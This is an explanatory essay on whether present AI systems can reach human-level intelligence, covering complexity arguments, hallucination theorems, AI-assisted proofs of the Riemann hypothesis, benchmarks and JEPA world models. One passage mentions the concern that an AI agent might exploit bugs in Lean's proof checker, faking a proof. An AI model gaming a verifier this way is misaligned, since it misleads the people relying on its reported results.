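The claim that AI-by-Learning is "intractable" depends on an unproven assumption. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for everything in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues describe AI-by-Learning as NP-hard. Because their proof uses random sampling, they have to assume that no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP. This assumption is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P and NP are different, which was still open in early December 2026.

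In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables. The hypothesis was that, at least in the worst case, the time needed must multiply by some fixed factor with every added variable. The running time of the algorithm that Anthropic (2026) published in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* grows more slowly than that, but it isn't polynomial. For example, a running time of 2 to the power √n, where n is the number of variables, would also be enough to refute the hypothesis, but for 10,000 variables it comes to about 10³⁰ steps, compared with 10¹² for n³.

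The theorem doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it still holds. But van Rooij and colleagues also write that learning would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data, and NP-hardness alone doesn't imply that. A quantity can grow faster than every polynomial and still be manageable at the sizes people care about. Researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis to get from NP-hardness to a definite running time, but they can no longer do that.

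This has had no practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the better version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions. No computer could store a problem of that size.

The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP are different at 96%. It had dropped from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, then rose when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP in November. If P equaled NP, the theorem would fail, and a computer could in principle find the shortest fast program that fits any set of data in polynomial time. A proof that they differ would support the theorem but wouldn't answer Guerzhoy's objection, which is about people.

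### Do small errors add up to certain failure?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has a much simpler argument against language models. As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes it, if each token has a probability e of being wrong, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. Cutting the error rate to a tenth only lets answers grow ten times as long before they become equally unreliable. LeCun thinks this is a reason to replace the design with one built around a world model.

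The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, that any error ruins the answer and that nothing later can repair it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyzes more formally how quality falls as an answer gets longer, but it also assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error.

It matters whether errors are independent. Suppose 1% of all tokens are wrong, but the errors all occur in one answer out of ten, on questions the model can't handle. Then the other nine answers contain no errors, even if they are 1,000 tokens long.

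Errors do tend to cluster, partly because the model reads its own output. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) tested two language models on multiplication. The last digit of a product is easy to find, since it depends only on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied. Yet the models often got it wrong when they had to write out the whole product, and did better when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits. LeCun's argument doesn't fully explain this, because the correct last digit doesn't depend on the earlier ones. The paper suggests that a model may detect that its output has gone wrong and then make more errors, since it learned to continue text in the style it finds.

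That is a real weakness, and it makes errors contagious. But a model that can detect an error can also learn to correct it. Suppose that an answer on the right track goes wrong with probability 1% at each token, and that an answer on the wrong track gets back with some other fixed probability at each token. The chance of being on the right track at the end is then:

| Chance of repair at each token | After 100 tokens | After 1,000 tokens |
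|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

If there is any chance of repairing an error, the figure levels off. LeCun's formula is the special case in the top row. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites evidence Gwern collected that a model's error rate sometimes falls as its written reasoning continues, which doesn't fit a steady accumulation of errors.

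The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder test, because one wrong line invalidates a proof. If each line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unfixable error, the proof would have had about a one-in-24-million chance of being correct. It is correct because the Lean checker rejects faulty steps, so Claude and Alpöge could find them and try again.

Mathematics is a favourable case because it has a perfect checker, which few other kinds of work have. When a model has to check its own work, it may repeat its mistake, and its chance of fixing the errors that matter could then be close to zero. So LeCun's argument still has some force for long tasks where nothing external shows that a step has failed. The formula does not determine how large that class of tasks is.

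### Must language models make things up?

Several theorems imply that an AI's false statements can't be eliminated altogether. The undecidability of the halting problem, for example, means that a program that answers yes or no to every question about whether a given program will halt must get some of them wrong. A program can avoid these errors only by sometimes declining to answer.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a result closer to everyday use, about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that nobody can work out from other facts. A model is calibrated if its probabilities are realistic, so that statements it gives a 10% chance are true about 10% of the time. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, then probably about a fifth of the birthdays people mention don't appear there at all. Ecologists use the same standard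 statistical estimate to guess how many species they have yet to see. A calibrated model has to leave about that much probability for birthdays it hasn't seen. Nothing in the training text shows which of those dates are right, so nearly all of that probability goes to false ones.

*Innovation* (2026) explains that this work defines hallucination without any notion of truth apart from the source of the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a new and correct theorem. This hardly matters for birthdays, but a model that never hallucinated in this sense could never discover anything.

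Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the analysis to models that respond to prompts. They show that the usual training objectives lead to errors even if every sentence in the training data is true. They also explain why later training doesn't stop models from guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Developers then choose models that do well on these tests.

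Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests are marked. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model that is right with probability p can expect p − 3(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is above 75%. A model trained on such tests should learn not to answer when it is less sure than that. Its text would no longer have realistic probabilities, but the theorem about calibrated models doesn't rule that out. They also point out that a simple program with a database and a calculator could avoid hallucinations completely by answering "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program wouldn't be much use. In practice, models differ widely in how often they guess.

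None of this counts in favour of a different AI design. The analysis by Kalai and colleagues doesn't depend on transformers or next-word prediction, and it also covers models that reason and search. A person would also make things up if they had to name a birthday for everyone they had ever heard of.

### From a single pass to a whole system

Many AI products now put a language model inside a larger system that runs the model repeatedly, executes the code it writes, looks things up for it and saves its notes in files. Merrill and Sabharwal cite an earlier proof by Dale Schuurmans that a language model with an external memory can imitate any Turing machine. A limited context window then matters less, just as a poor memory matters less to a mathematician with a pad of paper. TC⁰ limits what the model can compute in a single pass, but it limits the whole system much less, because the system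 can use many passes and store the results.

A limit on learning would be more serious, because files and search engines don't help much if training never produces a model that can use them well. Van Rooij and colleagues let Dr. Ingenia use any method, so if their theorem held for human behaviour, it would also hold for whole systems and for whatever design replaces the transformer. It would rule out learning from human data as a route to strong AI.

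To prove that present AI designs cannot produce strong AI, someone would first need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour. Guerzhoy regards the lack of one as a basic barrier to such proofs.

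## How much of the gap have present systems closed?

If no theorem shows what present AI designs can't do, the best evidence is what they have done. The sceptical argument implies that digital computers will stall at some unspecified point short of human intelligence, and its weaker version implies the same for today's trained networks. But people have named particular tasks that they expected to need more than present AI, and until November 2026 one of these was proving the Riemann hypothesis.

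### The mathematics of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth. OpenAI proved that it doesn't, because a suitable outside force can make the fluid's speed become infinite in a finite time. The official problem allows such a force. Landymore (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense...* that the company set 10,000 AI agents to work for 88 hours.

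On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who also relied heavily on AI, proved the same thing for a fluid with no outside force. Tao (2026) outlines their strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer first builds an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact one.

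In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can.

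This affects many practical problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links, and Khot's conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Aaronson's October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse*.

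### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. If true, it gives the best possible limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

Mathematicians had already proved a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, limits how many points such a curve can have by constructing a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at each point, as x² has a zero repeated twice at x = 0. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each point counts ten times, there can be at most 100 points. The method doesn't carry over directly to the primes, because nothing about whole numbers obviously corresponds to a repeated zero.

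*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which convert one kind of highly symmetric function into another. The chain would have about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

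Alpöge works at Anthropic and used one of its internal models. Instead of an ordinary paper, he released a library of 175,187 files in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, containing around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a prose version ran past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument.

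Nobody has to read all this to know that the theorem is true. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules, whoever or whatever wrote it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that volunteers established within about a day:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
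2. The files compile without errors, as dozens of people found on their own machines.
3. The theorem that the files prove is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two separate tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid according to Lean's own kernel and several checkers that other people wrote in different programming languages.

The extra checkers mattered because AI had also become good at finding bugs. Bugs in Lean's kernel and its rivals spiked briefly earlier in 2026, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he hadn't seen an agent do this unless asked to, but as a precaution he had built a checker with its own proof of correctness. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

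On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted this version too.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, thinks that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis alone, and argues that an AGI wouldn't have needed a human mathematician to guide it. Alpöge's account supports the first point, since he chose the approach and found the setting where it would work. Claude also had Mathlib and, according to a number theorist whom Torres cites, drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But people also build on earlier work and collaborate. The proof shows that a trained network can contribute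 decisive ideas to mathematics at the highest level, but not that it can do so without direction.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof seems a better example of AI working alone, but mathematicians accused the company of using their work. The October results are less ambiguous because most came from single prompts.

### Did the proof need a breakthrough in AI?

In an October 2026 podcast interview, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis was out of reach for existing AI and that a proof would take something more. He guessed that people working with AI might get further around 2050. The proof came five weeks later, as Zador points out in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. Tao may have been right about the models he had seen, which may not have included Anthropic's internal one. But that model runs on ordinary digital computers, so the proof didn't require a new kind of machine.

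Zador compares Claude's Riemann proof to Deep Blue's chess. Every theorem follows from the axioms by some path through a huge tree of possible arguments, and he thinks Claude found the path by searching more widely than any person could. To test this, he sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof's steps came from 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. He sorted the steps automatically, relying partly on file names, so these figures are rough.

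But the comparison with Deep Blue can mislead. Deep Blue could examine every legal move for several turns ahead, whereas the number of possible mathematical arguments grows so quickly that no computer could try more than a tiny fraction of them. A search that succeeds among so many possibilities must be very good at choosing where to look, an ability people call intuition in a mathematician.

### Is a proof that nobody understands a solution?

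In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) deny that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They argue that a real solution needs both a logical proof, which a machine can check, and an intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. Mathematicians used to produce the two together, because none could write an enormously complicated logical proof without understanding why the theorem was true, but AI can now produce the first without the second. They compare a bare answer to the "42" that a computer gives as the meaning of life in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they make the same objection to the Riemann proof.

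Many mathematicians share the complaint. James Maynard of Oxford found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from OpenAI's proof. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in computer-checked mathematics, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). Reading the written version of the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't necessarily help. A paper that Torres describes found that it doesn't correspond to the Lean proof released with it, so someone who understood the written version would have understood an argument that Lean never checked.

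Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages that no one can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't digested. In the other response, Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stay bad at the rest.

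So far it has been noticeably worse at the rest. The mathematician Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, often uses language models in his research and finds that their paragraphs look sensible but the text as a whole goes nowhere. They spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in passing. He has seen little evidence that they can build a theory over time. He thinks a theorem is worth knowing even when its proof is unilluminating, but that the work isn't finished.

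Idrissi's position seems right, and it separates two questions that De Toffoli and Duede's objection conflates. One is whether a proof enlightens its readers, which concerns its value to mathematics. The other is whether a machine has the ability to find proofs that the best mathematicians couldn't, and the answer is now yes. But strong AI has to match people across all intellectual tasks, including explaining proofs.

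There are early signs that AI can help with explanation too. The short version of the Riemann proof took five days, and Rubinstein has used three AI systems to draft a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, but the guide depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

### Puzzles designed to defeat memorisation

A mathematical result shows how skilled a system is. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because anyone can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula divides how hard it was to generalise to a task by the sum of the knowledge the system started with and the experience it needed, then averages the result over many tasks.

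AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself to learn chess. A grandmaster plays perhaps tens of thousands in a lifetime. AlphaZero is the better player, but on Chollet's definition the grandmaster may well be more intelligent.

Chollet designed a test called ARC, now ARC-AGI, to fit the definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same unstated rule, such as "fill each closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles secret, so remembering old answers shouldn't help.

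ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, has released three versions:

| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3: 0%; GPT-4o: 5% | OpenAI's o3 (December 2024): 76%, or 88% with 172 times the compute |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | o3: about 3% | Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026): 85% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Every leading model: below 1% | |

People averaged about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, so the best system's score went from almost zero to well above the human average in under a year. This is evidence against the view that trained networks can only repeat what they have seen, but it doesn't show that they became efficient learners in Chollet's sense. Developers can train on the public puzzles and generate huge numbers of similar ones, which adds to the experience in his formula. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, and o3's highest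 score took an enormous amount of computing.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small video games that come with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions a system uses compared with people. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI earns 1% for that level instead of 10%. Scores below 1% mean that the models of March 2026 learned new games far less efficiently than people, which is what Chollet set out to measure. They don't mean that the models failed at more than 99% of the levels. Those models are older than any of the proofs described above, and the launch scores can't show how their successors would do.

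### How long a task can an AI agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests them on tasks closer to a day's work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on software tasks lasting from a few seconds to many hours. They then gave the same tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve relating each agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the agent needs.

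Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and it has grown faster since. In November 2025, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Three months later, it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. By late 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

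These estimates are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20 for Opus 4.5, and from 6 hours to 98 for Opus 4.6. Few tasks are long enough to find out where the newest agents fail. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since each one is self-contained and usually has an automatic test for success.

A 50% success rate isn't much use for work that has to be right. METR also estimated that Opus 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of 27 minutes. With these two points we can work out the rest of its curve:

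| Time the task takes a person | Chance that Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The top row extrapolates the curve further than the data justify, and a few faulty tasks could lower its value. Still, the table explains why the same agent can seem astonishing to someone who tries it on a hard problem and unreliable to someone who needs it to solve a hundred easy ones correctly.

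### Do the benchmarks mislead?

Landgrebe and Smith expect trained networks to fail in conditions that differ from their training data, and in *Why machines will still not rule the world* they argue that high benchmark scores are no evidence against this. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that leading developers used to advertise their models. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, because the test or its answers had got into their training data, a problem known as contamination.

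These two faults push the scores in opposite directions. Many of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse than it is. The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or about a sixth of the benchmark. If none of those could be passed legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the top models were near 80%. Contamination makes a model look better than it is, as do tests that are too lenient. METR reported in March 2026 that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed.

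Leading models at first scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that isn't publicly available, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith emphasize this contrast but concede that it arises partly because the newer problems are longer and harder. They also cite other tests. When researchers hid the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could still guess them, which is difficult unless the model has seen the question before. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

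All this is a good reason to distrust small differences between scores on public tests, but it is weak evidence that the ability is missing. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the audits provide no empirical case against AGI being possible.

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests on material withheld during training will show that machines can't cope with sequences of text absent from their training data. A previously open problem is close to the purest test of this kind. No training set contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because nobody had one, and a proof checker rejects an invalid proof however fluent it is. Landgrebe and Smith's paper is dated 9 October 2026, three days after OpenAI released that proof and six weeks before Alpöge released his. Companies choose which successes to announce, so we can't use open problems to measure how often the systems fail, but they do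 show that the successes aren't memorised.

### Where the same systems still fail

The models that prove theorems often give a wrong answer when they could decline to answer. AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and allows a model to decline. Among the questions a model doesn't get right, the firm measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

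If each model knew the answers to 60 questions out of 100, Astra would get about 24 of the other 40 wrong and decline 16, while Argon would get one or two wrong and decline the rest. A difference this large between two language models fits the view of Kalai and colleagues that models guess because the usual tests reward guessing.

Physical control is another weak point. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, again GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is remarkable for a system trained mainly on text and code, but an employer would not accept that failure rate from a person doing simple physical work.

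AI models' poor judgement about research may be their most revealing failure. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*), two scored near chance and one scored below it.

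With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score between 40% and 60%. The best model's score may therefore be due to chance, and Astra's below-chance score doesn't necessarily mean it was worse than guessing. But the gap between 60% and 77% is too large to be mostly luck, and the newer models showed no sign of closing it.

Present models also learn little from experience after training. A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so anything it learns on a job has to stay in its context window or in notes it can reread. *CL-bench* (2026) tested how well models learn from material given to them in context, such as an invented legal system or the manual for an unfamiliar product. Ten leading models of the time solved 17% of the tasks on average, and the best solved 24%.

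A model can still accomplish a lot with notes. Claude and Alpöge's 819,000 theorems and lemmas were a kind of memory, because later steps could use any earlier result without proving it again. But Lean had checked each entry, and no comparable tool can check a model's notes on how to handle a difficult client.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, though they also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. AI's record so far mostly fits this description. Where a program can check the answer, developers can train a model on millions of attempts, and the finished system can keep trying until an answer passes. Nobody has an automatic check for whether a research proposal is promising or an explanation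 is clear.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers the possibility that AI will solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The same pattern leads the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Williams and Mowshowitz both quote, to the more alarming conclusion that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, including making better AI.

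Some weaknesses are in tasks that aren't open-ended, where success is easy to check. A simulator can tell whether a humanoid has finished its task, and a person can look up the answer to a factual question, yet the same model did badly on both tests. Developers could train for such tasks, and Argon's 4% shows that at least the guessing can be changed. TASTE is harder to train for. Even people match the experts' verdicts only about three-quarters of the time, so a model trained on those verdicts would be learning from noisy data.

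## Which missing piece do researchers say needs a breakthrough?

Many AI researchers think that current designs need more than extra computing power. In an often-cited survey from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

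Smith (2025) reports 475 respondents in *Report on the future of AI research*. The 76% may come from a smaller group, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31%, or about 147 people, answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI. The field also moves fast, and the respondents had seen none of the results of 2026. No later survey seems to have repeated the question.

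The question was about scaling, so the answers don't show how many respondents doubt that digital computers can produce AGI. In the chapter on embodied AI, which Alan Mackworth chaired, the panel saw "no intrinsic obstacles to building intelligent embodied agents capable of human-level performance". Someone can agree with that and still belong to the 76% if they hold the weaker version of the sceptical argument, that computers need better programs.

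*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the dispute over scaling "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". People who think scaling isn't enough also disagree about what is missing.

### Predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun thinks the missing piece is a world model. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes an April 2026 lecture in which he defined this as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A robot with a world model can predict the results of several actions and choose the one with the best result. LeCun thinks AI agents built on language models mostly act without being able to predict what their actions will do. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build AI systems with world models.

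Training a network on video to get a world model is harder than training a language model on text, because video has far more possible continuations. A language model's next token is one of only a hundred thousand or so, while a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels can take about 10⁴⁷³⁰⁰⁰ different forms. Video generators fill in plausible details, down to every leaf on a tree, although nobody could predict the leaves and a robot seldom needs that information. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes LeCun's conclusion that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world".

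His own design, the joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, predicts a summary of the next picture instead of the picture itself. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small version, with LeCun among the authors. Its training works like this:

1. A network called the encoder turns a camera picture into a list of 192 numbers, the picture's encoding.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this encoding and an action, such as a movement of a robot arm, and predicts the encoding of the next picture.
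3. The encoder turns the actual next picture into an encoding too. The error is the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one.
4. The training program adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the error.

The networks could reach zero error without learning anything if the encoder gave every picture the same list of numbers. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA has gone into preventing it. Maes and colleagues add a penalty that is small only if the encodings spread out like a bell curve in every direction. Checking all 192 dimensions together would be hard, so the program picks 1,024 random directions and tests the spread along each one. Training minimises the prediction error plus a tenth of the penalty.

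To plan, the program encodes the current view and a picture of the goal. It generates random sequences of actions, uses the predictor to estimate where each would lead, and measures how far each result is from the goal. It keeps the best sequences, generates new ones that resemble them, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first part of the best plan, then looks again and makes a new one.

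Suppose that encodings had just two numbers, that a block is now at (1, 1) and that the goal is (4, 1):

| Imagined plan | Predicted encoding | Squared distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push right twice | (3, 1) | 1 |
| Push up twice | (1, 3) | 13 |
| Push left once | (0, 1) | 16 |

The program would push the block to the right. If the encoder had collapsed, all three plans and the goal would have the same encoding, so every distance would be zero and the program could not rank the plans.

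Both networks in LeWorldModel are transformers. So JEPA doesn't replace the transformer, and its novelty is in what the transformer learns to predict.

### What world models have achieved

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, tried the method on real robot arms. They trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. They tested it in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings, and compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate the actions in demonstrations. Each figure below comes from 20 attempts:

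| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 10% | 65% |

It took 16 seconds to plan each action. With Cosmos, a model that generates video, planning took four minutes per action and worked less well. But to move an object, the robot needed people to give it pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and the researchers had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked.

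Later systems are faster and more reliable. The planner in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) uses the same encoder and takes 1.2 seconds. After extra training on 200 recordings from its own arm, it completed 85 of 100 attempts when given a picture of the goal, compared with 60 for a more conventional JEPA planner. Given a typed instruction, it completed 94 of 100. *LeWAM* (2026) trains a single model that can either act at once or plan first. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studies how to scale up robotic world models, so scaling is still relevant with a new design.

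Errors compound in world models too, although LeCun treats compounding as a reason to abandon language models. When an operator typed four instructions in a row, the arm in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* completed 11 of 15 sequences. If each instruction had a 94% chance of success, all four would succeed 78% of the time, or in about 12 of 15 sequences. Assran and colleagues warn that predictions get worse the further ahead they go, as do Maes and colleagues. Looking again after each step helps, but the plans in LeWorldModel still cover only a short time.

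Some evidence suggests that these models learn about physics and not only appearances. When Maes and colleagues made an object jump suddenly to another place, LeWorldModel's prediction error rose sharply, but it rose much less when the object changed colour. A practical drawback, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), is that JEPA produces lists of numbers that people can't read and ordinary software can't use.

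These results support LeCun's view that encodings are a good basis for controlling robots, but not his stronger claim that language models are "completely useless" with sensor data. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, succeeded in most of its attempts to control the simulated humanoid. An agent that finishes a day's programming work also has to anticipate what its changes will do, at least inside a computer.

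LeCun's argument about data is also weak. He estimates that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a child's eyes send as much to the brain in four years. But children born blind miss nearly all of that and grow up just as intelligent. They still touch things and move around, so experience with acting may matter more than the amount of data. The AAAI panel also thought that watching video doesn't teach a system how to act, which would explain why Assran and colleagues needed the 62 hours of robot recordings.

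### Learning without forgetting

A robot with an excellent world model would still learn nothing lasting from a day's work if its weights stayed fixed. In Patel's summary, Richard Sutton argues that language models can't learn on the job, an ability researchers call continual learning, and that they will need a new architecture to do so, however large they get.

Developers could keep training a model after its release, but the new training can erase what it learned before. The toy digit reader from earlier shows how. Its weight for the centre square was 1, its weights for the top and bottom of the middle column were 0, and the other six were −1. Suppose someone wants it to read the numerals used in Egypt, where a 1 is still an upright stroke but a 0 is a dot.

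The dot inks only the centre square, so it scores 1 and the program wrongly answers "1". The training procedure subtracts 1 from the centre weight, which becomes 0. The dot now scores 0, and the program correctly answers "0". But the upright 1 depended on the same weight and now scores 0 as well, so the program can no longer read it. Training on the dot did nothing to preserve what the program had learned about the 1, and this kind of loss is called catastrophic forgetting.

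The program has enough weights to learn all three symbols. If the trainer shows it the 1 again and then the dot, two more corrections set the weights for the top and bottom of the middle column to 1 and leave the centre weight at 0. The program then reads the 1, the dot and the old ring-shaped 0 correctly. Mixing old examples with new ones therefore prevents forgetting, but for a large language model this means retraining on a lot of old text with every update.

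Changing the weights less would protect old knowledge but slow down new learning. Riemer, a researcher quoted in IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, calls this trade-off the "stability-plasticity dilemma".

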